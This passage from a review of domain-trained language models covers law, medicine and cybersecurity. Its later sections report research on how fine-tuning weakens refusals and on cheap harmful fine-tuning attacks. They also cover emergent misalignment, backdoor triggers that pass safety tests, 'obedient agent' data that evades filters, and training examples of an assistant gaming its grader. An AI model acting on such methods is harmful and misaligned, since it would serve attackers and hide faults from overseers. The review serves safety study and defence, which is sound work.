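| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 30.6 | 7.80 | 26% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 27.8 | 7.70 | 40% |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 32 billion | 27.3 | 7.60 | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 25.6 | 7.50 | 45% |

LegalMidm has a large lead in overlap scores but almost none in the ratings. The test examples came from the same collections as its fine-tuning data, so unlike the other models, it had been trained on the expected format and phrasing. Drafting a complaint in the expected form is useful to a lawyer, but it doesn't show that the model knows more law. Its multiple-choice lead is better evidence of knowledge, though imprecise because the test had only 100 questions.

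Comparing LegalMidm with the general version of Mi:dm is fairer. In one of the team's experiments, legal training raised the overlap from 23.4 to 37.3 and the rating from 6.99 to 7.65. This training included both continued pretraining and fine-tuning on legal tasks, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The study of the Chinese model LuWen comes closer to separating the effects of continued pretraining and fine-tuning (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*). The researchers continued training Baichuan, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on 200 gigabytes of text that was 20% legal and 80% general. They then fine-tuned it on 100,000 examples, 30% of them legal. For comparison, they fine-tuned Baichuan on legal examples without the continued pretraining. People scored the answers to 40 or 50 questions per task.

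| Task | GPT-3.5 | Baichuan with fine-tuning only | LuWen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising legal documents | 67.3 | 47.9 | 71.6 |
| Answering questions about statutes | 38.0 | 44.0 | 84.0 |
| Reasoning about a judgment | 42.7 | 29.2 | 53.7 |

Wu and colleagues attribute LuWen's lead over the fine-tuned Baichuan to continued pretraining. But LuWen also has a search system that finds relevant statutes and cases and puts them in the prompt. If the search system was on during these tests, it could account for much of the lead, especially the 40 points on statutes.

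LuWen did less well on China's judicial examination, answering 18% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for GPT-3.5. LuWen beat GPT-3.5 on other tasks, but that version of GPT-3.5 dated from June 2023, so those results are weak evidence of how LuWen compares with the general models of 2026. A chat version of Baichuan 2 scored zero on the examination because it avoided answering, so its score doesn't measure how much law it knew.

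A Portuguese study covers law, medicine and accounting. As Doll and colleagues summarise it, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2025) continued the training of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on specialised text. At every size, the specialised models did better than their general counterparts for the same amount of computing, and the advantage grew with size. The study measured only how well the models predicted the answers to multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether they would also write better contracts or medical advice.

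### Medicine

Doubts about specialised medical models arose as early as 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts and no special medical training, beat Google's specialist Med-PaLM 2 by a large margin on medical questions (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). The two models differed in far more than medical training, so the result did not show that such training was useless.

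Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared seven medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each with the exact model it was adapted from. For each model and test, they tried 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of example questions and kept the combination that worked best on a separate set of questions. They counted a difference as a win or loss only if it was statistically significant.

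With three example questions in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral won more often than it lost both with and without examples, and its base model was weak. Meditron is a version of Llama 2 trained further on 48.1 billion tokens of medical papers and guidelines, according to *MedLLM* (2026). It won no comparisons at either of its two sizes.

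Jeong and colleagues also showed that a less careful test could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. Without example questions, the medical models won 9.4% of the fair comparisons. When the researchers chose prompts to suit only the medical model and counted every difference, however small, they won 70.5%.

Many of the losses may reflect the format of the answers more than medical knowledge. When the software forced models to choose one of the answer letters, medical models lost only 14.7% of the comparisons that included examples, and ties rose to 74.1%. Medical training apparently made some models worse at answering in the required format without greatly changing their medical knowledge.

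An extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), added three more medical models and questions about patients' notes. With examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons on notes and lost 56.7%.

Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel beat its base model on seven of eight datasets of clinical notes, and the first version of Med42 did so on six. Both were built from a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, and both were trained on conversations as well as medical text. As in finance, some of the improvement probably came from practice at answering questions. When the prompt included examples, Clinical-Camel lost its advantage, but Med42 kept most of its own.

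Medical training might still give a better starting point for fine-tuning. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same questions, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher than their counterparts on exam-style questions but showed no consistent advantage on patients' notes.

The most likely reason for these results is that the general models had already trained on much of the same material. Most of the medical models had trained on papers from PubMed, which is also part of common general corpora such as the Pile. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test based on clinical text, also points to the medical models' outdated base models and their training on journal articles instead of patient records.

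By contrast, *Med42-v2* (2024) reports better scores than the Llama 3 models it was built on. Jeong and colleagues left Med42 out of their tests on exam questions because its training data had included questions from the same collections. In their tests on patients' notes, with no examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter version did better than its base model on three datasets and worse on one, while the 70-billion-parameter version did better on one and worse on two. Neither result is strong evidence for or against the medical training.

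### Medicine in German

Domain text has helped more in German, where general models have seen less medical writing. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), Doll and colleagues used a classifier to select 7.3 million medical documents from 428 million German web documents. They trained three general assistants further on this text, then merged each retrained model with its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions. The table shows average accuracy on four German medical tests.

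| Model | Original | After medical text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

The smaller models' gains of 6 to 7 points are well beyond the standard errors of about 1.7 points, but the largest model's gain could be due to chance. BioMistral, which was trained mainly on English papers, scored only 43.6%, less than the general Mistral 7B in the table, so medical text in one language is evidently a poor substitute for medical text in another.

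The specialised Qwen model almost matched the general 24-billion-parameter model on anatomy and clinical knowledge, but scored 15 points lower on questions from medical licensing exams. As side effects of training, the specialised models gave longer answers and sometimes mixed languages.

Doll and colleagues' later study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, tracked eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters through the same kind of training. It tested each model at 18 points, using exam questions and a second model that compared its written answers with the original model's. The written answers reached 90% of their total improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy did so after 3.5 billion. Ratings for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, but ratings for factual accuracy kept rising until the end.

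A model can therefore sound like a doctor before it has learned the medical knowledge. A developer who relied on another model's preferences might stop training after half the text that the model needed. The difference in speed is uncertain because it comes from only six models and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, the results on HealthBench, a test with marking criteria written by doctors, support the concern. Only two of the eight models scored better than their originals.

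### Specialised models against the strongest general ones

Most buyers care more about which available model is best than about whether medical text improved a particular base model. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built to exclude questions that models might have seen in training, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best specialised model, Baichuan M3, at 25.6%. Baichuan M3 still beat another leading general model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%.

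Commercial tools for doctors have also fared badly. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared two of them, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general models. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026 tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as TechTarget reported in *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the main scores:

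| System | Licensing-exam questions | Realistic health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Best general model | 97.4% (Gemini) | 88.0% (GPT) |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

The general models also did better on questions that doctors had asked in practice. A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* objected that flaws in the study's design undermined its conclusions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), by contrast, experts ranked OpenEvidence first. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

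These studies compare whole products, which can differ in their underlying models, search tools and instructions as well as their training text. They help a hospital choose between products but cannot show what domain training contributed. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it gives a similar warning about its results.

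MedGemma, a medical version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3, was the exception in the HIV study, where its 27-billion-parameter model often came second. It also did well in *PsychiatryBench*, averaging 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. MedGemma was strongest at recalling facts and classifying disorders, but it scored 82% on planning treatment, well behind the best general models.

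### Where domain training still pays

MedGemma's main advantage is that it needs little computing. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, its 4-billion-parameter version needed 1/500 as much as the most compute-intensive model in the comparison. MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images and did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 on general tests. In the experiments with Qwen, training improved the written answers of the smallest models about ten times as much per unit of computing as those of the largest.

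Privacy is another reason to use a small model. Doll and colleagues argue that data-protection rules make it impractical for German hospitals to send patients' information to an outside company, so the hospitals need models they can run themselves. The open-weight models they could run are still much weaker at complicated work. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks in patient-record systems, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks, while the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%. Gains of a few points on exam-style tests would not close that gap.

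On a narrow task, private data can make even a tiny model useful. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 100 million parameters that was trained on one hospital's records to sort patients' requests. It did better than a general model with 7 billion parameters and a medical chatbot, neither of which had been trained on the hospital's data. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was lopsided, but a general model could not have learned the hospital's categories and rules from the web.

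An organisation that trains its own model also has to keep it up to date. Jeong and colleagues observe that a medical version typically comes out after each new general model, so specialised models tend to lag behind. A bank could afford to repeat Ponnock's $20 of training whenever a better base model came out, but repeating BloombergGPT's $2.67 million of training would be much harder to justify.

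## How domain training changes a model's safety behaviour

Training a finished assistant on medical, financial or programming text can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, even if every example is accurate and harmless. If the examples contain bad advice, the model may also start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. If they contain many facts that are new to the model, it may get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Developers can prevent much of this damage with little effort, but standard safety tests can miss the damage that remains.

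### How harmless text weakens refusals

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an assistant on 5,000 medical questions, each with a good, helpful answer. Because no example shows a refusal, the weights that produced the model's refusals can drift, and the model can lose its ability to refuse, much as it loses knowledge of other subjects during domain training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, suggest that a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may add to the problem.

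Their experiments were the first to show clearly that harmless data can have this effect. They fine-tuned two assistants for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the assistants 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer received a 5, the most harmful rating.

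| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Refusals weakened most for requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Deliberate attacks weakened safety far more. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

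Fine-tuning on medical data can weaken a model's refusals, as can fine-tuning on broader datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters complied with 33 to 38% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the published medical model UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Domain training therefore doesn't have to weaken refusals, but a developer can't assume that it won't.

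### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared ways of preventing this loss of safety behaviour. They first gave base models safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths, programming or judging the sentiment of film reviews.

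After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B complied with 66.0% of harmful requests when trained on maths, 46.4% when trained on programming and 6.2% when trained on film reviews. The first two rates are much higher than those Qi and colleagues measured. The studies used different tests, but the Llama models' safety training was also brief, which probably made their refusals easier to remove than a commercial assistant's.

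The most reliable remedy was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before fine-tuning, the developer stores some safety examples together with the raw scores that the safe model gives each possible next token. Fine-tuning then minimises

loss = loss on the new task + λ × average of (current score − stored score)²

The second term penalises the model for responding differently to the stored requests, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no stored examples because it keeps the model's activations on the new data close to those of the safe model. SafeInstr, the simplest of the three, mixes safety examples into the training data.

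The table shows results for Llama 2 trained on maths data. In some runs, the team replaced part of the maths data with harmful requests and answers, as an attacker might. The last two columns come from the runs with 10% harmful data.

| Method | Harmful requests answered: clean data | 10% harmful data | 20% harmful data | Maths accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
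| SafeInstr | not given | 5.8% | not given | 21.4% | not given |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

DER used 250 safety examples, equal to 5% of the maths data. When 10% of the training data was harmful, cutting these to 50 raised the rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%, so DER needs little safety data. Its main drawback is that the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, which would be a nuisance in a medical assistant whose users ask about overdoses. A model trained with LwF refused far fewer of these requests, but LwF failed when 20% of the training data was harmful.

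Mixing in safety examples did less for GPT-3.5. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data, the rate of the most harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20 to 22%, still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. They point out that the model originally learned to refuse through reinforcement learning, and that imitating examples of refusals may not fully restore that behaviour.

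### Wrong advice in one field

A model can also become harmful in ways that its training examples never showed, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The original study also trained two control models, one on secure answers to the same requests and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests.

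Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar financial dataset, which contains advice to put emergency savings into volatile assets and to borrow to speculate. Turner's team tested models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 14 billion could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

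Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, ran the best test of whether the subject or the quality of the data was responsible. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 questions, most unrelated to the training field. Wrong answers in every field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. For example, a copy trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

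The advice in these experiments was deliberately wrong, so the results show a risk from inaccurate domain data and give no reason to avoid medicine or finance as subjects. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss them. In mixtures of 6,000 correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. Well-edited medical text should have an error rate far below 25%, but answers scraped from forums or written by a weak model might not.

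Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that accurate data can cause. Wang and colleagues looked for malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, while Qi and colleagues looked for compliance with harmful requests. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect doesn't depend on erasing refusals. Accurate data doesn't always prevent emergent misalignment, since GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after a few steps of training on harmless text written by people.

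### Why the misbehaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues think that the model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes wrong advice more probable, which lowers the loss on training examples that contain wrong advice. But the same character also recommends crimes and insults people, so the model's behaviour changes on other subjects too.

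They tested this with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens. Among the features that became more active after training on bad advice, one responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. These results show that the feature influences the behaviour, but they don't prove that the model adopts a whole character.

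Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the training data before any fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cos(activations for the question, average activations for the training questions)

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so similar questions have a small distance. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Distance made no difference when the team prompted a model to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it.

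Changing the format of the data, by rewriting bad advice as programming exercises or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Format may also explain why the advice datasets had stronger effects than insecure code, since most test questions are also requests for advice or opinions.

The correlation has some weaknesses. The researchers reported the layer with the best result for each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. In the three advice datasets, the questions closest to the training data tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) support the general point in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that misalignment is broad but uneven, and that activations from before fine-tuning can help predict where it appears. The two explanations are also partly compatible,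 since training could strengthen malicious features that then become active mainly on questions resembling the training data.

### When clean data hides or strengthens the harm

Diluting the bad examples in a dataset with good ones often seems to prevent misalignment on standard tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on equal parts of bad advice and ordinary conversation, and five showed negligible misalignment. The sixth, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, showed 18%.

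Dubiński and colleagues found that the remaining misalignment can be hidden. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with that prompt was still 22.3%. The control in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose had a similar flaw. GPT-4.1 trained on that data seemed safe on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

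In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reported that clean data can even strengthen the effect of bad examples. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples in total. The bad examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion used to judge its work, under a system prompt stating that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt.

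| Training data | Misaligned answers under the grading prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% |
| Bad examples only | 6.7% |
| 20% bad, 80% the model's own answers | 15.7% |
| 20% bad, 80% Alpaca | 9.7% |
| 20% bad, 80% programming instructions | 8.8% |
| 20% bad, 80% school maths | 6.0% |

About 194 bad examples in a mixture did more harm than 970 on their own. Under the normal prompt, the model trained on its own answers was no worse than the original.

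A second experiment shows the effect more clearly. A copy of Qwen3-8B told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research showed that a model can pass on traits to another copy of itself through such data. A copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

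Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad examples, the task (writing lists) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, and training tends to link the trait to the task. An ordinary conversation doesn't include that task, so the trait stays hidden. The clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better clue. The predicted strength of the trait when the name appears is

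L = 1 / (1 + c/n_bad + c/(a + q × n_clean))

n_bad and n_clean are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the bad one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. The team uses illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 bad examples and a perfect match (q = 1), these values give an L of about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples.

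Clean data therefore strengthens the effect only if the clean examples involve a similar task and lack some feature that the bad ones share. There must also be enough bad examples, about 500 in the German experiment. Training on risky financial advice, by contrast, made the model misaligned on every prompt even without clean data. Adding a trigger and diluting the data with general instructions then confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, which protected most users but left a hidden fault.

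A curator who relies on dilution should test the model trained on the final mixture, since a suspicious batch may look harmless when tested alone. The test prompts should imitate the format of each source. For example, if all the bad answers in a medical dataset came from one supplier that puts the same header on every record, that header could become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing, but have not tested this. Their language experiments used two small models and deliberately constructed data, and did not cover pretraining, so nobody knows how often the effect occurs in practice.

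### New facts and false answers

Accurate domain data can also make a model less truthful. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions, such as where a town is. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the dataset while keeping its size fixed.

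The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its answers to other questions got worse, roughly in proportion:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the share that consists of unknown facts it has learned to answer. Suppose half of the facts are unknown. If training stops when the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.5%. If training continues until the model has learned everything, the formula gives 36.4%.

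The damage was worst when all the training facts were unknown to the model. On questions that the original model had reliably answered, accuracy was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm, but neither helps a company that wants to teach the model new facts.

Later studies looked for the cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies and found that hallucination was worst when every fact of one type was new, for example when the training data gave universities only for unfamiliar people. This more than halved accuracy on other questions of that type. The model's attention to the person's name fell and it relied more on the surrounding wording, so the errors spread to similarly worded questions. When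 familiar facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy returned almost to the level of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) traces the hallucinations to interference between similar names. Teaching a model about invented places with realistic names made it forget facts about real ones. Teaching it up to a million facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the effect.

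One way to limit forgetting during fine-tuning resembles the methods for preserving refusals. The developer keeps a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalises the model when its next-token probabilities differ from the copy's. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on familiar facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. With the penalty it fell by about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. If the aim is only to teach a new task, the developer can instead train just the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The model then learned about 1% of the new facts but kept almost all the old ones. In a more realistic test on Alpaca, accuracy fell by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training. These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

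### Screening the data and repairing the model

Toxicity filters are poor at finding fine-tuning data that weakens safety. Qi and colleagues ran the toxicity filter Perspective on 100 harmful requests and their harmful answers, and it flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers. GPT-4, given a written policy, flagged all 100 examples. But neither tool flagged any of ten harmless-looking conversations in which the assistant takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on those ten conversations for five epochs raised its rate of the most harmful answers from 0% to 49.1%.

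Harmless domain data is harder still to screen, because it contains nothing for such a filter to detect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. According to research summarised in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken safety the most. A curator could hardly remove all of those from a medical or financial dataset, so adding safety examples is more practical.

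Screening is better used to check facts, since inaccurate advice causes emergent misalignment. Developers can also monitor the model's internal features. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which their behavioural tests detected no misalignment.

A small amount of data can repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. It therefore helps to use good examples from the field that caused the problem.

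This repair can also leave a small amount of hidden misalignment. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for Python formatting, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. When they instead mixed good and bad data in a single round of training, they found rates of over 20%.

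A model can pass a safety test after a repair and still have a deliberately planted trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to answer harmful requests that ended with three particular words and to refuse those that did not. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests in the normal safety test, and to 63.3% when the requests ended with the three words.

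## Cybersecurity text, which some developers add and others remove

System administrators read public reports of software flaws to learn what to repair, and attackers can read the same reports to learn what to look for. Both can also use program code and the write-ups of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems. Cisco and Trend Micro have trained models on large amounts of such text to help defenders. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed it from a model's training data before publishing the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic instead control what people can do with their models' cybersecurity abilities, or who can use them. Adding the text raised small models' scores on security exams by a few points. A large model kept most of its hacking ability when the text was removed from its training data.

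### Collecting security text

Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B by continuing to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B on security text. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* that they did a new crawl of the web because general corpora filter out this kind of text. FineWeb, for example, keeps only pages that a classifier rates as fairly likely to be in English, and descriptions of vulnerabilities can be rejected because they contain so much code and so many abbreviations.

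The crawl collected more than 4 terabytes of raw data, of which about 0.6% remained as clean text. A list of some 800 security terms caught most of the relevant pages but also many irrelevant ones. The team therefore had Gemini label 26,000 documents and used them to train a small classifier, which reached an F1 score of 0.924. The team also tried common quality rules on a sample of 1,000 documents, but dropped most of the rules because they removed pages from two of the field's standard databases. The finished corpus had 5.1 billion tokens.

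In *Primus*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) at Trend Micro, a security company, collected 191 million tokens from trusted sources, more than half of them from vulnerability records. They trained a classifier on this collection and used it to find similar pages in FineWeb. They set the threshold at just 0.003, the score below which less than half of the pages were about security. Deduplication cut the result from 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion.

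*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), from universities in Abu Dhabi, Bonn and Milan, used the most text. The team also searched FineWeb with a classifier, then mixed in general educational pages at a 30% replay ratio. They split the result into 20 parts and, to save computing, trained on only 5, which held 11.7 billion tokens including the general pages. They added 0.85 billion tokens from selected security sources, such as manuals, reference frameworks and penetration testers' write-ups.

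Trend Micro's classifier labeled 0.1% of FineWeb's roughly 15 trillion tokens as security text, and RedSage's labeled 0.6%, both before deduplication. A developer who is adding security text can tolerate this uncertainty, since stray general pages serve as replay, but for one who is removing it, the choice of definition changes what the model no longer learns. Even the broader definition would leave most ordinary program code in the training data, and a model can also learn to find flaws from that code.

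### What the models gained

The table compares Foundation-Sec-8B with the model it was built on and with a much larger version of Llama.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on threat intelligence | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| Matching vulnerabilities to types of weakness | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| CyberMetric (general security knowledge) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
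| SecBench (general security knowledge) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% |

The gains on the first two tests are much larger than the variation between runs, but the small drop on SecBench could be due to chance. Foundation-Sec-8B scored about as well on threat intelligence as a model nearly nine times its size, but far lower than that model on broader security knowledge. It also lost 2.4 points on MMLU, the general knowledge exam.

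Yu and colleagues report that continued pretraining improved Llama's combined score on seven security tests by 15.9%. That figure overstates the gain because it is relative to a small total. They added six scores and subtracted the seventh, which is the average error in rating a vulnerability's severity. About half of the improvement came from that error falling from 1.27 to 1.09. The average of the other six scores rose from 59.4% to 62.5%.

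Apart from the severity ratings, the Primus model also gained most on matching vulnerabilities to types of weakness, where its score rose from 59.1% to 67.8%. The vulnerability database behind this test is public, so a model might have memorised some answers. The Primus results give some evidence against that. Training on the trusted sources alone, which consist mostly of vulnerability records, raised the score only to 61.0%, while training on the web pages alone raised it to 66.8%. But the web pages contained about 13 times as much text.

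RedSage's largest gains over its baselines were 5.6 points on security tests and 5.1 on general ones. Suryanto and colleagues also trained the model on 266,000 synthetic security conversations, as well as general instructions and preference data, and the general material probably accounts for much of the improvement outside security.

Instead of learning about threats in training, a model can look them up. SecGemini, a Google model connected to live threat information, scored about 86% on both threat-intelligence tests, far ahead of Foundation-Sec-8B. The two also have different underlying models, so the live information may not explain the whole lead. Looking things up is useful because new vulnerabilities appear every day, but it may require sending sensitive data to another company. To avoid this, Suryanto and colleagues built RedSage to run on an organisation's own machines.

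Most of these tests measure knowledge or classification, so they give little indication of whether an 8-billion-parameter model could carry out or stop an attack.

### Safety after security training

Fine-tuning on security data can weaken a model's safeguards, as can fine-tuning on medical or financial data. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) introduces a "pseudo-malicious" dataset for measuring this effect. Models fine-tuned on it scored up to 92.5% on the CyberMetric benchmark but became more vulnerable to several attacks from a standard list of security risks. For example, they leaked sensitive information more readily and were easier to take over with instructions hidden in a text. The second weakness is a particular problem for a security assistant, because much of what it reads may come from attackers.

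Yu and colleagues saw no such damage when they ran Garak, an automated tool that probes models for weaknesses, on a Primus model. Its results did not differ significantly from Llama's. Their fine-tuning examples were harmless, such as explaining an alert or correcting a faulty configuration. They had also merged the trained model with the original in a ratio of three to one, which restored most of its ability to follow instructions and may have preserved its safety too. The contrast suggests that the choice of examples and the training method matter more than the subject, though the two studies used different tests.

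Security developers sometimes want to remove a model's refusals. Kassianik and colleagues list the restrictions on commercial models among the obstacles defenders face. WhiteRabbitNeo, a family of models for penetration testers, is deliberately uncensored. In Cisco's tests, its 8-billion-parameter version scored 62.9% on threat intelligence, almost the same as Llama's 62.3%, so making the model more willing to help evidently added little to its knowledge.

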